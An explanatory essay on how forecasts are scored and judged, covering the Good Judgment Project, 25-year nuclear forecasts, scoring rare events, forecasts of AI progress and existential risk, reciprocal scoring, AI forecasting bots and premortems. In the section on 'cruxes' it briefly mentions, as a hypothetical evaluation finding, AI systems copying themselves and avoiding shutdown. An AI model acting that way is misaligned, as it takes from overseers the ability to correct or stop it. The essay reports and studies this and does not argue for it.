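In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years of the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could update their answers at any time.

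The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of the tournament's volunteers about 45 minutes of training in starting from the base rate of similar events, averaging several estimates and watching for overconfidence. They also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. At the end of the first year, they put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people they called superforecasters, into five teams of their own.

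The table gives average scores in the second year, on Brier's 0-to-2 scale, for questions that were open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

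In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the score by 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. The superforecasters' score was about half that of untrained people working alone. The effect of training is modest and uneven (trained teams started slightly worse than untrained ones), but worthwhile for 45 minutes of training.

The project also combined individual forecasts into one. Its best formula gave more weight to better forecasters and to recent forecasts, then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. This push makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose three people start at even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Together, the three pieces justify about 93%, because each multiplies the odds by 7/3. If all three people had read the same newspaper article instead, 70% would still be right. Tetlock therefore recommends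 a bigger push when forecasters' viewpoints are more diverse.

### Learning or talent?

These experiments don't show that scoring makes people better forecasters. Everyone in the project could see their own scores, so there was no unscored group to compare them with. There is some indirect evidence that scoring helps. Mellers and colleagues point out that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors are all well calibrated, and all get clear and repeated feedback. But people who returned for another year of the tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, which suggests that people don't learn much from a year of scores alone.

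Scores are more clearly useful for finding people who already forecast well. The top 2% in the first year did not fall back towards the average in the second, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports the same result for the following year. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of 743 of the participants, also found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Higher scores on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted greater accuracy.

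It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' advantage was talent. The researchers put all of the best forecasters into elite teams instead of leaving a random half where they were, so nobody can separate the effect of talent from the effect of having elite teammates. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and people who update often can take more news into account. But they were already well ahead in the first week, so later effort cannot fully explain their advantage. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created".

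Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improves forecasts by 8% to 12% and that selecting superforecasters improves them by 25% to 40%. An organisation that wants better forecasts should therefore probably put more effort into finding good forecasters than into training everyone, though it needs scores from many questions to find them.

### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to score

Most of the project's forecasts covered the next one to six months, whereas decisions about energy or weapons depend on what will happen decades ahead. Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate past forecasts of ten years or more had been, but could learn very little from them. He described the result in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder that makes such forecasts itself.

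Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but Muehlhauser's contractors found no figures for that exact year. Few forecasters had said how confident they were, which also made their forecasts hard to score. If half of someone's predictions come true, their confidence was about right if they gave each one a 50% chance, but far too high if they gave each one 90%.

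Even a high success rate may mean only that the questions were easy. Judging skill requires comparing the forecasts with those of a simple method, such as extending the current trend, on the same questions, which was seldom possible. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since in most cases nobody seems to have planned to check their answers. The old exercises were rarely experiments, so they could not show why one method had done better than another.

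Muehlhauser could not find any study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided these problems, so whether long-range forecasting works remains an open question. He also looked into the common claim that the accuracy of Tetlock's experts fell to chance after five years. He found that it did fall towards chance, but by less than he had assumed.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked some experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 all of the forecast dates had passed. Tetlock and colleagues published the results in 2024 and credited Muehlhauser with prodding them to do it.

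They had chosen things that change slowly but not never. In both years they asked how likely each of about 20 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. The table shows the average scores on the 0-to-1 scale, including scores for two simple rules. One rule always forecast no change, and the other always gave the actual frequency of change. The second rule had an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that frequency beforehand.

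| Questions | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always the base rate | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

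Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the other forecasters, almost entirely because they were better at discrimination, which means telling apart the countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers from those that would not. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that declared within 25 years and 9% to countries that did not, compared with 52% and 13% from the other forecasters. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

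Specialists had no advantage on borders, although both groups did better than the simple rules. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering of a bomb follows well-understood principles, while the causes of secession do not. This fits Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for expertise, since specialists can learn only the regularities that exist.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in the study. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and forecasters were classed as specialists based on how they described their own work. They spent about a minute on each country. The scale had steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 2% had to round it to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The questions were chosen to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period they covered turned out to be relatively calm.

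Another weakness is that only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea. However, the specialists' lead grew slightly when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired the bomb. The study refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but it gives little idea of how many other subjects are as predictable as nuclear proliferation.

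### How many questions a rare event needs

One surprising event can reverse a ranking of forecasters. In September 2011 the Good Judgment Project asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at the base rate of about 20% and reasonably lowered their estimates over time. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On this question, where lower scores are better, trained teams scored 1.44 against 1.31 for untrained people working alone. Such surprises mostly averaged out over 199 questions in two years, but averaging takes far longer for rare events.

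Suppose that each of a series of independent events has a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 1% every time, and a complacent one says 0.1%. When an event happens, the correct forecaster scores 0.9801 and the complacent one 0.9980, so the correct forecaster gains 0.0179. When it doesn't, the complacent forecaster gains 0.000099. The correct forecaster's average advantage per question is

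0.01 × 0.0179 − 0.99 × 0.000099 ≈ 0.000081

The difference between the two scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.00179. Over n questions, the standard error of the average difference is that figure divided by √n. For the correct forecaster's advantage to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck,

0.000081 = 2 × 0.00179 / √n

which gives n ≈ 2,000. At the pace of the Good Judgment Project, this would take 20 years, even if every question concerned an independent 1% risk. By contrast, if events happen 70% of the time, it takes only about 84 questions to separate a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 50%.

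The Brier score exposes forecasters who overstate small risks much faster than those who understate them. Suppose the true risk is 1%, an alarmist says 10% and a complacent forecaster says 0.1%. Both are wrong by a factor of ten, but about 20 questions are enough to tell the alarmist from a forecaster who correctly says 1%. There is an 82% chance that nothing happens over those 20 questions, and the complacent forecaster then has the best score of the three. Honest probabilities still give the best score on average, but a forecaster who wants to win a short contest, or keep a reputation until retirement, has a reason to understate small risks.

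For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues recommend using the logarithmic score for catastrophes. If f is the forecast probability, the score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. Like the Brier score, it rewards honesty, but it gives a much larger penalty for dismissing something that then happens. If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% have almost the same Brier score, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Using the logarithmic score roughly halves the number of questions needed in the example, to about 1,070. That is still far more than anyone could ask about nuclear war or a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions.

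### Forecasting catastrophes

A score tells us little about how well someone judges such risks. In 1997, specialists in proliferation put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while other forecasters put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no one used one, but with the same reasoning they would have scored worse if someone had.

Since nobody can score catastrophe forecasts directly, people must use indirect evidence to decide whom to believe. They can look at a forecaster's record on more common events, but this assumes that the skill carries over. Tetlock and colleagues suggest it may not, because people who excel at forecasting ordinary fluctuations may be the ones who fail to foresee an extreme event. Forecasters can also give probabilities for earlier steps towards a disaster, such as whether a country will resume nuclear testing.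 Those questions resolve sooner and more often, but they test only part of the argument behind a catastrophe forecast.

Even a convincing record may not help us decide which group of forecasters to trust, because their forecasts may be nearly the same. When Tetlock asked about the chance of nuclear war, the specialists' average was 29% over 50 years and 40% over 100 years, while the other forecasters said 30% and 42%.

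## How accurate have forecasts about AI and extinction risk been?

Forecasters disagree far more about AI than about nuclear war. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, one group put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and another put it at 0.12%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. If one group had forecast recent events much better than the other, that might be a reason to trust its forecasts for the rest of the century.

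### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, making forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much.

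By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored the answers in a report that year. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
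| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that.

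By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

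The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and the rules do well on these. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

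Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. The tournament so far gives no reason to prefer the pessimists or the optimists, but the lack of correlation is only weak evidence that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one. With only 38 questions, luck would hide part of any real relationship. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

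### Forecasts made since the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and others. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the November and December 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

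A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%, so the score is a rough measure of ability. However, the forecasters were predicting the score itself, and the typical expert was wrong by about five years.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

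Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Two of his five formal forecasts were much too slow, and he counted the other three as within his range, although some of those questions had not yet closed. His forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment, so the underestimates were mostly about what AI can do.

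A different choice of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and judged that only one had come true, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. In the other four, forecasters expected too much too soon, such as AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger and Todd can both be right, because bold predictions attract attention but have little effect on the median of a survey.

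Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and had publicly argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Writing down tasks and probabilities in advance leaves a forecaster less room to choose which forecasts to review. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks that year, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. The author still had to judge the results, and delegated much of that work to AI models.

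### Surprises in mathematics

Forecasters made some of their largest errors about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that its AI agents had found for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

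A median of 2054 still allows some chance of an earlier date. If a researcher thought the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. The proof was therefore a big surprise to a typical researcher, but they need not have thought it impossible.

Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had not expected AI to master FrontierMath so quickly. He had also thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

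### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Because the scenario contained many numbers and dates, they could check its accuracy as time passed.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software engineering, reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but the company reached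 a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025 rather than June.

The overall grade depends on choices the graders made. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%, but they considered these figures less informative. One important measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It was growing at 104% of the pace predicted by a central version of their original model, but at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve they had published, which contained an error.

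At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives a range from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the transition to come somewhat later than this simple calculation implied, because growth in computing power and staff would probably slow.

Their forecasts have since moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

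The November forecast relied on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to research speed five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in February the same measure had been behind. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was real.

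### What forecasters learned

The clearest sign of learning comes from earlier forecasts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, the researchers' probabilities were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. Two years of results on a few benchmarks are too little evidence to tell whether the researchers had learned a lasting lesson or were lucky.

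Todd identified two mistakes in his own forecasts. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he did not know whether this would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older one, but the faster trend continued. He had also misjudged how steady progress appears in benchmark scores. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A score of 2% that doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years, while a forecast that adds two points every six months reaches only 10%. Todd says his forecasts were more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, though this is his own assessment of a small number of forecasts.

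Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their assumptions too. Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability before it could replace software engineers, and that the length of task it could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. In April 2026 he revised these figures to one year and four months. Starting from three-hour tasks, and counting 2,000 working hours in a year, the old assumptions imply about five years of steady doubling and the new ones about three. (Their model also allows the doublings to speed up.)

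The choice between one year and three was a judgement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be enough. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, which give them some check on the original method.

Expecting faster progress would not make every forecast more accurate. Respondents to one survey predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%, so a higher forecast would have been further off. Higher forecasts would have helped the expert panel, whose forecasts in December 2025 were still much too low even though the institute had reported the same error three months earlier.

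### Why a missed benchmark says little about catastrophe

AI can be more capable than someone expected without being more likely to cause a catastrophe. In the institute's 2023 study, the sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by these figures gives roughly the risk they saw if such AI arrives, which is 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. If the sceptics became certain that it would arrive, their overall estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

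The groups disagreed mostly about what would happen next: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

Faster progress is more relevant to the groups' disagreement about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic who was counting on centuries to prepare has good reason to reconsider after the last two years. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI and the sceptics giving 30%.

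### Questions that could change people's minds

These forecasts can't be scored until 2100, so Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates of the risk. Their study, later published as *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (2025), had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. All 22 read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

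To measure how useful a question was, the researchers asked participants how likely an event was and what they would believe if it did or did not happen. In one of their examples, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower this to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%:

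0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

This must be true of any consistent forecaster, because someone who expects new evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it now. A question is informative if its possible answers would change the estimate a lot. Learning the answer can also be expected to bring two people's estimates closer together if they disagree about which answer is likely.

One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Learning about AI's economic effects or its progress in many abilities would do little to narrow it, which is another reason missed benchmarks have not settled the argument.

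The debate changed participants' estimates little. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and wanted to see real demonstrations of danger. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments, and to the many species that died out after humans arrived.

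The study was small, and its concerned participants came through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Their 20% figure therefore can't be taken as the view of AI experts in general. The institute also suggests that a better question may be hard to find, because if a single near-term question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

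### Reciprocal scoring

Another method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters without waiting for the event. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups, and each person tries to predict another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to try to forecast the event accurately, the best strategy is to do the same.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if two of them know that the third always works hard, and that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, they have to work hard as well to win.

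The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast things such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One randomly assigned group could win a prize for accuracy, another for predicting what a panel of superforecasters would forecast, and a third by lottery. The table shows the typical error in each group, in standard deviations relative to the average error in the lottery group. Lower scores are better.

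| Prize for | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Predicting the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring was nearly as good as rewarding accuracy directly, and slightly worse when participants had to describe the whole range of possible outcomes. The questions were about the near future, and people had good reason to expect the panel to be accurate on them.

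In August 2020 the researchers tried it on a question that nobody could score, how 13 possible policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Forecasters had to assume that each policy started immediately, with everything else the same. Comparing forecasts "if there is a mask mandate" and "if there is not" would have been misleading, because a government is more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying. Two separate teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives of any single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

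The teams also forecast total deaths without any new policy, which can be compared with the reported numbers. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, but deaths had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Although the teams agreed about the policies, they badly underestimated the number of deaths.

Agreement is therefore not proof of accuracy. Forecasters may share a bias, and anyone who notices it can score better by copying it. Karger and colleagues reply that teams with strong records should have few predictable biases. But in the 2022 tournament superforecasters were predictably low on AI, and a prize for matching their forecasts would have rewarded the same mistake. The choice of panel would matter even more for extinction, where someone predicting the sceptics' forecast would answer about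 0.12% and someone predicting the concerned group's would answer about 20%. Reciprocal scoring can motivate people to think hard about a question, but it cannot show which panel is right.

Forecasters may also ignore information they think the other group lacks. This is less of a problem in large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from those beliefs, by about 15% on average.

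### AI forecasters

AI systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on many short-range questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs competitions between AI forecasting programs ("bots") and its team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score difference between the professionals and a team of the best bots in each season. A negative score means the professionals did better.

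| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was so small that, if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce one at least that large more than 90% of the time. This does not prove that they were equal. For the previous season, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot in the summer. Choosing good bots mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

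The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026 from the institute's own benchmark. Earlier that year, the expert panel had forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on that benchmark. The median answers were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Many respondents doubted that an AI win would mean much.

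Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Those superforecasters had also worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may copy prediction markets, where people bet on events. Forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. These are fair criticisms of the benchmark, but the Metaculus results are harder to dismiss because Metaculus's professionals made new forecasts each season.

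Bots could help with the problem of sample size. It takes about 2,000 questions to tell a good forecaster of 1% risks from a complacent one, and few people could answer that many carefully. A bot could, so researchers could test its judgement of uncommon events that happen somewhere every year, such as coups. But the test could not include a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI, and a bot's forecast of that would have to rest on the same disputed arguments as everyone else's.

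## Can red teams, premortems and war games stand in for real failures?

An organisation that can't wait for events to test its plan can look for possible failures in advance. It might have a red team attack the plan, or run a premortem, in which a team imagines that the plan has already failed and explains why. It might also hold a war game, in which people play the different sides in a conflict or crisis and respond to each other's moves.

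Suppose a hospital plans to move all its prescriptions from paper to computer over one weekend. A red team tries to place a dangerous order and finds that the new software accepts ten times the safe dose of a common drug. This weakness is real, and anyone can confirm it by repeating the order.

In a war game, one group might play criminals who lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, while other groups play the managers of that hospital and its neighbour. The first hospital sends its ambulances to the neighbour, whose managers have just switched off the same software as a precaution. Each decision is sensible by itself, and the players see the problem only when both are played out together.

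A premortem produces a list of imagined causes of failure, which may or may not be real.

### A premortem on the hospital's plan

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a method in which the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. At the hospital, the leader might say that six months have passed and the wards have gone back to paper after a patient's death. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all. Afterwards the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

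| Who | Imagined cause of the failure | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Handwritten notes about allergies never reached the new system | Compare 200 transferred records with the paper ones |
| Night nurse | Nine nurses shared two computers, so they entered orders hours late | Try the software on one night shift |
| Engineer | The network failed and nobody had a list of patients' medicines | Print each ward's list every four hours |
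| Doctor | The software gave so many warnings that doctors stopped reading them | Count the warnings during a trial on one ward |

The pharmacist's worry is easy to check in an afternoon, but the doctor's is harder because people may take months to start ignoring warnings. Several responses also suggest starting with one ward, where a mistake would do less harm and the staff could still go back to paper.

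A premortem works partly by getting people to say what they already know. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had stayed silent through a long kickoff meeting said during the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. McDermott (2023) recalls a class in which Klein demonstrated how a polite request for criticism can fail. Klein handed out the agenda and asked for comments, and nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed that the order of events was odd.

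### What the "30%" figure means

Klein writes in his article that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He credits this finding to a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Business writers have often repeated the claim.

The experiments showed something weaker than Klein claims. Collins reports in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. A team that would have listed 10 causes might list 13, but all three extra causes could be wrong. Testing the claim as Klein words it would require knowing what caused the outcome.

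Gallop came closer to doing this in *How to Catch a Black Swan*. In the experiment, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers received a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at finding serious risks that its planners had missed. This is the best evidence that the extra reasons can be useful, but it comes from only about 20 teams and one project.

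*Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) reports two further studies. In one, 111 auditors from a large accounting firm identified more and better fraud risks with a premortem than with brainstorming. In the other, of 187 students in six classes, premortems helped team members see each other's points of view throughout the term.

Other researchers have measured how premortems affect confidence in a plan. Collins describes an experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students evaluated a plan for an influenza outbreak. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Once the students had thought of solutions, confidence rose again, and it rose most in the premortem group. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop among 53 students, compared with imagining that the plan had succeeded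 or doing an unrelated task. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Nobody carried out the influenza plan, so we can't tell whether the students' confidence became more accurate.

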